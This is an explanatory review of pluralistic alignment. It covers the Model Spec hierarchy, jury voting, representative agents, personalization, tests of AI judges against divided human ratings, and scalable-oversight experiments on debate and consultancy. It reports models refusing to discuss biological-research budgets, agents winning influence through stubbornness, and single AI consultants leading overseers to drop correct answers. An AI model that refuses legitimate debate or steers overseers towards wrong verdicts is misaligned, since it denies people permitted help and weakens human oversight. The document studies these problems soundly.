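Sorensen and colleagues measured how far language models' survey answers were from those of people in the United States and Japan, before and after the training that turns the models into chatbots. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For Google's Gemma, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for the United States and from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japan. Most of the other models also moved away from the human answers, and their answers became less varied. Early training teaches a model to reproduce the proportions in its training text, while later training pushes it towards answers with high rewards. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't measure how current models behave.

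*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, found a similar lack of variety in a larger comparison. The preferences of about 15,000 people in five countries varied more than the answers of 21 language models. Asking several chatbots is therefore a poor substitute for asking several people. The lack of variety also limits which preferences can be collected, because annotators cannot choose an answer that no model has written.

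### Rules written by the developer

None of the three targets determines who draws up the list of reasonable answers, which perspectives a user may select, or which population a model should match. The developer can write rules that decide these questions, let a group of represented people vote on them, or leave the choice to each user.

OpenAI relies mainly on rules, which it publishes in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organizes these rules around five values. Models should serve what people actually intend, cause as little harm as possible, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Application developers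 direct the models within those boundaries, and users direct them within the limits that OpenAI and the developers set.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged. Only the Spec can contain top-level rules. Users can explicitly override the principles at their own level, and even indirect signs of what the user wants can override the weakest rules, called guidelines. If describing all sides of the street question were a default that users can override, a resident who wanted only the case for exemptions could ask for it.

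The new version also has guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what a person prefers, so the central rules call for some personalization. But OpenAI warns in the Spec against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In the Spec's example, when a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret it, but should not treat its prediction of what the user might decide as the user's decision. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could tell a resident how a street closure would affect her disabled neighbour, and still help her write to the council in favour of the closure.

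Under this system, annotators apply the designers' judgement to more cases, so merged labels are usually enough to train the model to follow the rules. The rules are public, so people who disagree with them can object to a particular sentence. The rules are less helpful where the values conflict. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach a model what to do in hard cases.

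Mowshowitz also disputes what OpenAI counts as style. The company retired much of its detailed style guidance, including sections that told models to love humanity and be curious. He considers these values, not styles. Whoever classifies rules as "values" or "style" also decides part of what users can change.

### A jury of represented people

Freedman proposes replacing part of the developer's judgement with a vote. The method starts with the individual reward models described earlier, which give each person their own weights on a few shared components. For each question, the language model writes several candidate answers. The reward models of a jury rank them, and a voting rule selects the one the chatbot gives. New people periodically judge a small set of comparisons and join the pool of possible jurors, so the jury can follow changes in public opinion without the developer retraining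 the whole system.

The voting rule can decide the outcome. Suppose that residents who want broad expansion and those who want current access both rank exemptions second. If each juror votes for one favourite, broad expansion wins with 45%. Under instant-runoff voting, the least popular option drops out and its supporters' votes move to their next choice. Current access drops out, and exemptions win by 55% to 45%.

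Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting because adding near-duplicate options does not change its result. If the language model wrote two slightly different versions of the plan for broad expansion, the plan's supporters might split between them. Exemptions would then win even a vote in which each person picks one favourite, although nobody had changed their mind.

Freedman tested the pipeline on simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, who voted on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The test compared four voting rules, using 200 random juries of 30 jurors each. When all jurors came from one century, the four rules usually chose the same answer in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, they did so on only one of the three questions. On marriage, the answer that instant-runoff voting chose most often won in just 41%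 of the juries, while the Borda count chose a different answer in 70%. So the voting rule and the random selection of jurors both matter most when people disagree, which is when a developer would want a jury.

The jurors' values were Freedman's own assumptions about each century, so the experiment demonstrates how the method works, not what real people would choose. Freedman also proves a limit on how outdated a jury can become. If the population's values move by at most δ between rounds of recruitment, and the jury includes people from the last ω rounds, then the average delay adds an error of at most

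(ω − 1) × δ / 2

With five rounds, that is 2δ. Keeping more rounds makes the jury larger and so more representative of the period it covers, but also more out of date.

Freedman argues that an explicit vote is easier to audit than a single pooled reward, and harder for a language model to exploit, because an answer has to satisfy many different jurors. But the jury can choose only among the answers the model writes. If those are as similar as the 21-model comparison suggests, the vote may make little difference. The votes are predictions, as in jury learning, so they carry less authority than real votes.

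A vote ignores how strongly people feel. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas that combine jurors' scores instead:

welfare = (average of score^(1 − α))^(1 / (1 − α))

The number α sets how much weight goes to the people who are worst off. When α is 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean. In the earlier example, answer A was worth 1.0 to a majority of 80% and 0.2 to the minority, and answer B was worth 0.7 and 0.6:

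| α | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Infinite (worst-off group only) | 0.20 | 0.60 |

A wins when α is 0 or 1, and B wins when it is 2 or more. The developer cannot determine which α to use by collecting more annotations, because the choice depends on a view about fairness.

### AI agents that argue on people's behalf

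Jurors' reward models rank answers but cannot give reasons or respond to other people's reasons. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that can do both. Each agent interviews the person it represents, then speaks for them in a discussion with other agents. After each round, a separate AI system drafts a policy and revises it in response to the arguments.

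In the main experiment, 746 people in the United States each took part in three processes for dividing a budget among four priorities, each on a different topic in AI safety. In one, an agent represented the participant. In another, the participant joined the discussion directly. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

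Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches one of their three measures of satisfaction. The other two give lower shares:

| Measure | Agent's lead over single AI | Direct participation's lead over single AI | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
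| Satisfaction, comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The leads are in standardized units, so they can be compared across measures. The agent and direct participation did not differ significantly on fairness. People who liked their agent often felt it had represented them accurately, but one participant wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled".

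Each participant dealt only with AI, even in the direct discussion, where the other four speakers were agents playing invented people. The study therefore measures how people feel about being represented, not whether agents can resolve a dispute between real groups. Participants split evenly when asked whether they preferred an agent or a discussion with other humans.

Agents may also agree too easily. In an earlier experiment, simulated people wrote policies in prose and agreed at the first opportunity in every discussion. Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets because more money for one priority leaves less for the others, which made disagreement harder to avoid.

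They then ran 5,947 budget discussions to find out what gives an agent influence, which they measured by how close the final budget was to the one its simulated person wanted. Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than stating them plainly. Agents also had more influence when they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and less when they ran on Mistral Large. Instructions to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

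These effects undermine the idea that one agent per person gives everyone an equal say. Someone who knows which instructions work, or can use a better model, gets a larger share of the budget without having a better argument or more supporters. Limiting message length, randomizing the speaking order and running every agent on the same model would remove some of the advantage. Cooperativeness is harder to deal with, because some people have good reason to be stubborn. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

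### A different model for each person

Gârbacea argues against combining preferences when each person can have what they want. A model trained on average preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. Suppose people split 60–40 on each of five unrelated questions, such as how long or formal responses should be. Only about 8% would be in the majority on all five, so a chatbot that always followed the majority would disappoint the other 92% on at least one.

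Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. This is plausible for length and tone, because one user's short answers do not affect another's long ones. She reports that personalized models do 15–30% better than non-personalized ones on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text. The gains over pooled preferences were much smaller when the PRISM participants judged their own chatbots, so the average benefit in ordinary conversation may be modest.

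Personalization cannot settle a question that needs one answer for everyone. A chatbot can explain a city's street plan differently to each resident, but the city can adopt only one plan. Wu and Bodhwani keep personalization separate from pluralistic alignment because predicting what one user wants doesn't show that a model represents the disagreement in a population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats personalization as a form of steerable pluralism, with the user's own values as the chosen perspective.

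Gârbacea would let style vary between users but keep accuracy and safety the same for everyone. She places value-laden topics between these, and would let developers personalize them only with transparency, user control and safeguards against reinforcing harmful views. Most questions on which people's values conflict fall into this middle category, so her framework is least definite about the cases where developers most need guidance.

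She acknowledges that a chatbot that always suits a user's current opinions may discourage the user from revising them. But training on pooled preferences can narrow opinion too. She cites research by Abdulhai and colleagues in which heavy use of language models was followed by a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. She would require even personalized chatbots to expose people to other views, which brings back the problem of deciding which ones.

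### Limits that no perspective may override

Each of these approaches needs some fixed limits. A model that exactly matched the answers of a population would repeat that population's harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and a model that adopted any perspective on request would adopt violent ones too. Sorensen and colleagues therefore allow top-down restrictions on which answers count as reasonable. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) called such limits "red-line principles" and based them on human safety and human rights. Mowshowitz reports that they are unchanged in the 2026 version.

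A limit can also exclude legitimate debate. Anthis and colleagues planned 6,000 discussions about how to divide a safety budget, but had to drop 53 because models refused to discuss biological research. Citizens might reasonably want to debate such a budget. A developer can look for such mistakes by asking people with different views to label refusals near the limit, and keeping each group's labels separate. If one group objects far more often than the others, the rule may be enforcing a contested opinion in the name of safety.

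### Minorities within groups

A model can represent every group and still get their members' views wrong. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that swapped the two figures would still match the overall 50–50 split but be badly wrong about both groups. The developer can detect this error only if the labels are linked to the groups.

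Dividing people into ever smaller groups soon leaves too few respondents in each group to estimate its views reliably. In a representative survey of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 2% of the population has about 20 respondents, and the margin of error for their views is roughly 22 percentage points. The same group would have no member on about 55% of randomly selected juries of 30. Reserving seats solves that problem for the groups the developer has thought of, but a disabled resident who wants broad expansion may still find that the juror in the seat for disabled residents votes against it.

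### Accountability for the limits

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as part of an effort to build AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Publishing the rules helps people understand them but doesn't give users a vote on them, and OpenAI still decides which rules users may override.

Juries and personal models leave similar decisions with the developer, who selects the jurors, the candidate answers and the voting rule, or decides which traits a personal model may adapt to. Gârbacea suggests that open deliberation and a right to contest decisions could make the limits legitimate, as they do for laws. For that to work, people who think a limit is unfair must be able to appeal to a body that can overrule the developer.

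## Testing AI judges against divided human ratings

Developers usually test whether an AI judge can replace human annotators by calculating how often it agrees with merged human labels on a sample of outputs. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, at least two annotators marked each of 300 answers as correct or incorrect, and a third settled any disagreements. The AI judge matched the resulting labels 92.67% of the time.

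Those annotators could check each answer against a reference answer, so most items probably left little room for disagreement. The same test is harder to interpret when people disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labeled each chatbot reply, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. An AI judge's agreement with the most common label depended heavily on how many annotators had chosen that label. An overall score hides this difference. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) list three possible explanations for a low score on contested items: the judge is wrong, the human label is wrong, or the text and the rules allow more than one label.

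### How a forced choice can hide agreement

The usual test can also go wrong when people and the judge agree about an item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, trace this problem to forms that accept only one answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), models a rating in three steps:

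1. The annotator finds one or more of the options reasonable. These options are the annotator's response set.
2. A slip of attention may add an option to the set or remove one.
3. If the form allows only one answer, the annotator picks one option from the set.

In matrix form,

forced choices = F × E × θ

Here θ lists the share of people with each response set, E holds the probabilities of slips, and F holds the probabilities of picking each option from each set.

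Suppose a form asks whether a comment is toxic. 30% of people accept only "yes", 30% accept only "no", and 40% find both answers reasonable. People who are torn choose "no", perhaps because they hesitate to accuse anyone. Judge A is an AI judge that, over many runs, finds the answers reasonable in the same proportions but chooses "yes" when torn. Judge B never finds both answers reasonable:

| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
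|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only "yes" | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Accept only "no" | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Accept both | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Choose "yes" when they must pick one | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Accept "yes", alone or with "no" | 70% | 70% | 30% |

The majority label is "no", so the usual test counts judge A's typical answer as wrong and judge B's as right. Comparing soft labels also favors judge B, because it matches the 30–70 split exactly. But a website that hides any comment at least half of people could reasonably call toxic should hide this one, which judge A would do and judge B would not.

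Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing, for each option, the share of people who accept it with the share of the judge's runs that accept it, then adding up the squared differences. The total is 0 for judge A and 0.16 for judge B.

A developer can't calculate these shares from forced choices alone. If 30% of people chose "yes", the share who would accept it could be anything from 30% to 100%. The missing number is β, the probability that someone who chose "no" would also have accepted "yes":

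share who accept "yes" = share who chose "yes" + β × share who chose "no"

In the example β is 40/70, or 0.57, and the formula gives 0.3 + 0.57 × 0.7 = 0.7.

Letting people tick both answers removes the effect of the forced choice, but not the effect of slips. If a quarter of the torn people overlook "yes", the recorded share who accept "yes" will be 60% instead of 70%. In the model, everyone also has the same rate of slips and the same habit when torn. If torn members of the group that a comment attacks chose "yes" and other torn people chose "no", using a single β would give wrong estimates of both groups' views.

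### How often the usual test picks the wrong judge

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by comparing response sets.

The earlier version, which had eight models, shows how this happens. Guerdan and colleagues put each question to each model in both formats, ten times per item, on tasks that included rating toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They found that the models resolve doubt very differently. For the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. The researchers then picked the best judge by each of several agreement measures and checked how well that judge would filter outputs as people would and estimate how common a property is. On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one measure, but Claude 3.5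 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28 to the error in that estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one task about whether a sentence follows from another, however, the judge with the best Cohen's kappa also gave the best estimate.

The human ratings in these experiments are partly simulated. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume values of β for people and used the range they had measured in the models. The 31% figure is therefore the worst result under plausible assumptions, and the real loss depends on how people respond when torn between options.

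Finding out is fairly cheap. In the experiments, asking both kinds of question about a small subset, with 100 paired ratings, was enough to pick judges almost as good as those picked with complete information. If a developer has only forced choices, the best substitute was the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the judge's proportions from people's:

divergence = Σ (share of people who chose label k) × ln(share of people who chose k / share of the judge's answers that are k)

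It did nearly as well as comparing response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Swapping the people and the judge in the formula gave worse results.

Guerdan and colleagues' first recommendation is to avoid the problem by adding a "maybe" option and telling everyone to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The instruction matters as much as the option. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), annotators and language models could choose either of two answers or "uncertain". For most models, the most common mismatch was that the annotator chose an answer and the model chose "uncertain". The paper concludes that most of the models' errors are mild. These mismatches may also mean that models and people differed in how much doubt they required before choosing "uncertain".

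### Comparing the judge with a held-out human

An agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do on the same test. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) works this out for three sets of human ratings from software engineering. In the first, three annotators rated each of 1,163 summaries of computer code for adequacy, conciseness and fluency. In the second, six annotators rated how well 400 commit messages (programmers' notes describing a change to their code) explained what had changed and why. In the third, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. For each set, He and colleagues used the AI judge that the original study had found best.

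Earlier studies often compared how well the judge agreed with the merged rating to how well people agreed with each other. This comparison favors the judge, because merged ratings contain less random error and are easier to match. If any two annotators' ratings correlate at 0.5, each annotator's ratings correlate at about 0.65 with the average of five others.

He and colleagues make the comparison fairer by holding out each annotator in turn and measuring how well that person's ratings agree with the median of the others'. They score the judge against the median of all the annotators. Both scores are chance-corrected:

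| Task | Held-out human | Best judge in the original study | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of summaries, Java code | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Adequacy of summaries, Python code | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages, why it changed | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
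| Readability of code | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The original judges all scored below the held-out human, although the difference was only 0.03 for explaining why code had changed and wasn't statistically significant for readability. The older comparison would have put the AI judge ahead of people on readability, because the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.23.

The three newer models did not close the gap, and none beat the original judge in more than four of the nine comparisons, which also include conciseness and fluency. These results may understate what the models can do, because He and colleagues reused prompts that the original studies had chosen for older models. Two methods that combine several AI agents' ratings reached the human level on readability but were not consistently better elsewhere.

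### Why judges seem to beat people on contested items

He and colleagues also sorted the items by how closely the annotators agreed. In the ratings on why code had changed, all six annotators gave the same rating to 21% of the messages, while for half of the messages their ratings differed by at least two points. In this contested half, GPT-4's agreement with the merged rating was 0.63 and people's agreement with each other was 0.40. GPT-4's lead shrank from 0.24 to 0.06 and was no longer significant when it was compared with the held-out human, who scored 0.57. The newer models scored between 0.50 and 0.56, so they too seemed to beat people only when compared with people's agreement with each other.

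Some of the remaining lead can come from how the researchers select contested items. Suppose two annotators answer yes-or-no questions, and the researchers keep only the items on which the two disagree. The annotators then agree with each other 0% of the time. Anyone else must agree with exactly one of them on every item, so a third party's average agreement with the two is 50%. An AI judge would therefore appear to understand people better than they understand each other, even if it answered at random.

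He and colleagues check for this in two ways. The split-panel control needs at least six annotators. Three determine which items are contested, and the other three supply the ratings for both the human and the AI scores. They repeated this for all 20 ways of choosing the first three. GPT-4's lead on contested messages fell to 0.03 on the question of why code had changed.

In the other control, one annotator acts as the judge, and the rest determine which items are contested and provide the ratings to match. Since this person is just another annotator, any lead over the others comes from how the items were selected. The effect can be large. On code summaries, which had three annotators each, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out human by 0.43 in both programming languages when all three annotators differed on a summary's adequacy. In the control, the human "judge" led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for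 Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same items, scored against the same two people.

These contested groups are small, with 23 Java and 68 Python summaries in the main analysis. The released data also don't identify the annotators, so the "held-out human" is a column of ratings from several people. He and colleagues rightly conclude only that the apparent advantage isn't evidence that the judge is better than people on contested items, nor is it evidence that the judge is worse.

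Selection distorts the comparison in the opposite direction on settled items. If a developer keeps only the messages that all six annotators rated the same, the held-out human must score 1.00. When He and colleagues selected messages using only the other five annotators' ratings, the human score fell to 0.93 for what had changed and 0.76 for why. GPT-4 still scored significantly lower, so selection alone did not explain its shortfall on settled messages.

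Developers who compare many judges often want one number. He and colleagues propose human-ceiling agreement, which measures how far a judge's ratings are from individual people's. It is 0 for a judge that draws ratings at random in the overall proportions, and 1 for a judge that is as close to people as they are to each other:

human-ceiling agreement = Σ w × (random distance − judge's distance) / Σ w × (random distance − human distance)

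The weight w of an item is the random distance minus the human distance, or 0 if that is negative. Suppose the random judge gives each rating from 1 to 5 equally often. If three people all rate an item 5, the human distance is 0 and the random distance is 2, so the weight is 2. If they rate it 1, 3 and 5, the human distance is 2.67 and the random distance is 1.73, so the weight is 0 and the item doesn't count.

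This weighting avoids penalizing a judge for missing a target that people couldn't agree on, but it also lets a judge score well while ignoring every view on the most divided items. The contested half of the messages got only 17% of the weight on the question of why code had changed. The score is useful for comparing judges on settled questions, but not for checking whether a judge represents people who disagree.

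### Better results with detailed rules

Other evidence is more favorable to AI judges. Nakamura and colleagues took classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts each. The three researchers labeled the texts separately, using the same written rules as 13 language models. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The researchers and models also disagreed mostly about the same texts. When the researchers clarified a vague set of rules, agreement rose among people and between people and models.

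The results differ from He and colleagues', probably because the tasks differ. Nakamura and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions under detailed rules, which is prescriptive annotation. Rating the fluency of a summary from 1 to 5 depends more on the rater's personal standards. The political science result may also be biased. The researchers wrote the rules with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, so the rules may have suited language models unusually well.

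Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several models on every text and sending people the texts on which the models disagree. This is a cheap way to find unclear rules, but it is less reliable for finding differences in values, because models can agree on a question that divides the public.

### Judges that always give the majority's answer

An AI judge can agree with people at a high rate while ignoring minority views. Suppose people split 70 to 30 between two answers on every item. Two randomly chosen people then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A judge that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time, which is more often than people agree with each other. A judge that gives each answer as often as people do on each item represents them better, but agrees with a random person only 58% of the time.

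*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced a statistical test of whether an AI judge can replace a human annotator. It requires the same people to have labeled every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items, picks a few human labels for each, and swaps one of them for the AI judge's label. If agreement among the mixed labels isn't meaningfully lower than among the human labels alone, the test supports replacing a human annotator with the AI judge. About 100 items are often enough, and language models passed in about half of the real cases the researchers tried.

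In a three-person panel from the example, average agreement is 58%. Replacing one person with the judge that always gives the majority answer raises it to 66%, because two of the three pairs now agree 70% of the time. The judge therefore passes the test easily. *AltRA-Test* describes its aim as preserving the signal that human annotators share, which is right when each item has one correct label. A developer who wants to know what a community thinks also needs to compare soft labels.

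### AI judges on divided preferences

Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge can be just as decisive when people are divided as when they agree. The judge compared two chatbot answers and could declare a tie. These are the shares of pairs in which it named a winner:

| How the annotators judged the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
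| Most called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| They preferred different answers | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| They strongly preferred different answers | 76.0% | 65.0% |

In MultiPref, where four people compared each pair, the judge named a winner as often when they disagreed as when they agreed. In HelpSteer2, it was somewhat less likely to name a winner when annotators disagreed in general, but not when there were strong preferences on both sides.

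Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call divided pairs ties, but that depends on what the developer wants from the judge. If it is meant to predict the majority's choice, naming a winner is correct even when the vote is three to one. A tie also hides whether people were divided or indifferent, as does a small gap between two reward scores. The result mainly shows that developers can't tell from this judge's verdict whether people would dispute it.

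Decisive verdicts are more harmful if the judge consistently favors the same kind of answer. When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When both answers were refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of their comparisons, while plain statements that the chatbot could not comply lost 71%. For ambiguous requests, the judge scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.48 out of 10 on average, and answers that asked the user what they meant 6.94. A chatbot designed to consistently refuse risky requests or ask for clarification would therefore get a lower score for a choice that many annotators support.

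Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. They used their rating classifier to find the 50 prompts most likely to divide people. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. In six others, a chatbot asked for clarification, and that chatbot lost in five of them.

They recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability. That would stop a benchmark from penalizing reasonable policies, but it would also hide how a judge handles those prompts. A developer can keep them in a separate set and report how often the judge agrees with each group of annotators instead of reporting its accuracy.

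### What to report about an AI judge

A developer who wants others to be able to interpret a judge's score can follow these steps:

1. State whether the judge should apply a rule, predict the majority's answer or reproduce the range of people's answers. Give people and the judge the same instructions.
2. Let both of them mark every acceptable answer, or add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie". If the human labels already exist as forced choices, collect about 100 new ratings in both formats and use them to estimate β.
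3. Get labels from at least six people per item on a random sample, with a lasting code for each person, and release the individual labels.
4. Use half of the annotators to sort the items into settled and contested, and the other half to score both the judge and a held-out human. Report how many items are in each group, with both scores and their margins of error.
5. On contested items, report the distance between the judge's soft label and people's. If annotators' codes are linked to relevant groups, report the judge's agreement with each group too.
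6. Test the judge on the job it will do. For a toxicity filter, this means counting how often it would hide the same comments as people at the chosen cutoff, and how far it misjudges the share of toxic comments.
7. Limit any claim that the judge can replace people to the tasks and levels of agreement at which it matched the held-out human, and send other items to human annotators.

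## Scoring overseers when experts disagree

People who take over the items that an AI judge handles badly may need AI help themselves. Nearly all oversight experiments measure the value of this help by scoring overseers against a reference label, and the score is much harder to interpret if the experts who produced that label disagreed.

### Why the experiments use known answers

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposes experiments on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human overseer decides between them. Supporters hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute, so that overseers can reach correct answers they could not have found alone. Developers want to use debate on questions that nobody can check, but Irving and Askell point out that on such a question "there is no way to measure whether debate produced the correct answer".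 They therefore want tasks where the experimenters know the answer and the overseer doesn't. They would also accept an answer on which experts agree, as an approximation to the truth.

When the correct answer isn't known, researchers can't tell whether an overseer was helped or misled. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong. After consultancy, 42.5% of participants changed their answer, and average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. After debate, 25% changed their answer, and confidence rose from 58 to 68. Accuracy fell slightly after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%, and rose after debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%. A researcher without the correct answers would see only the changes in answers and confidence,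 and might conclude that consultancy helped more.

### Debate on unfamiliar facts

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair contrasted the claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s with the claim that it merely funded research into them and lost interest. Participants without relevant expertise chose a statement and rated their confidence. They then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that reliable supersonic aircraft don't exist, so the researchers could count changes of mind in both directions.

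The study had 507 participants across five experiments. These are the results of the two that compare most directly:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Started right and ended wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Started wrong and ended right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |

Debate and consultancy corrected mistaken participants about equally often, but debate, unlike consultancy, seldom led participants to abandon a correct answer. This difference is stronger evidence for debate than the debate group's rise in accuracy, because that group started below the 50% expected from guessing and so had more room to improve. The groups' final accuracies differ by 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

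It is also unclear whether participants learned anything beyond the statement under debate. When the second question concerned a different aspect of the same topic, 58.4% answered correctly, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues still read this result as a sign that the benefit carries over, because it is close to the 57.6% in the main debate experiment.

Merging participants' answers did help. The researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took each group's majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or to 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. The 62.5% figure is roughly what Condorcet's theorem predicts for questions with one correct answer, since the majority of three independent voters who are each right 58% of the time is right 62% of the time. In a separate experiment,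 letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

In an appendix, Carro and colleagues explain why they required a ground truth. They wanted participants to have prior beliefs, but the topics on which people hold the strongest beliefs, such as divisive political issues, often have no verifiable answer. An experiment on those topics could show that debate changes minds, but this "would not necessarily indicate improved judgment quality". Nor would it show that the overseers' verdicts are a better signal for training a model to be honest. They plan to study these topics separately, using other measures such as bias and fairness.

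The answers in the researchers' own experiment still depend on their judgement. They took the true statements from sources such as NASA and wrote the false ones themselves, and no domain experts checked either set.

### Debate on facts that divide the public

A question can divide the public and still have a known answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged several claims, across a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions. In both formats, OpenAI's GPT-4o argued from sources, and participants could ask it questions.

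| Participants | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate improved accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream participants and sceptics. Consultancy made mainstream participants less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Mainstream participants gave up a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates. The opposite effects of consultancy are the main reason for the result Rahman and colleagues emphasize, that debate's lead over consultancy was larger for mainstream participants (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant).

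Participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent. When a consultant argued against their initial answer, they switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. Researchers can calculate this difference only because they know which consultants were right.

Perspectivists have little reason to object to the single reference label here, because the participants' task was to find a fact and Rahman and colleagues selected claims that reliable sources could verify. Scoring sceptics by their agreement with other sceptics would have counted a shared mistake as a success.

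### Letting AI systems settle their own disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) reported better results from having AI systems cooperate than from having them debate. Two models that have given different answers look for the crux of their disagreement, meaning the premise or step it depends on. For up to five rounds, each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

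No people took part. The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. These are average accuracies over 12 combinations of models and question sets:

| Help given to the AI judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate arguments, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |

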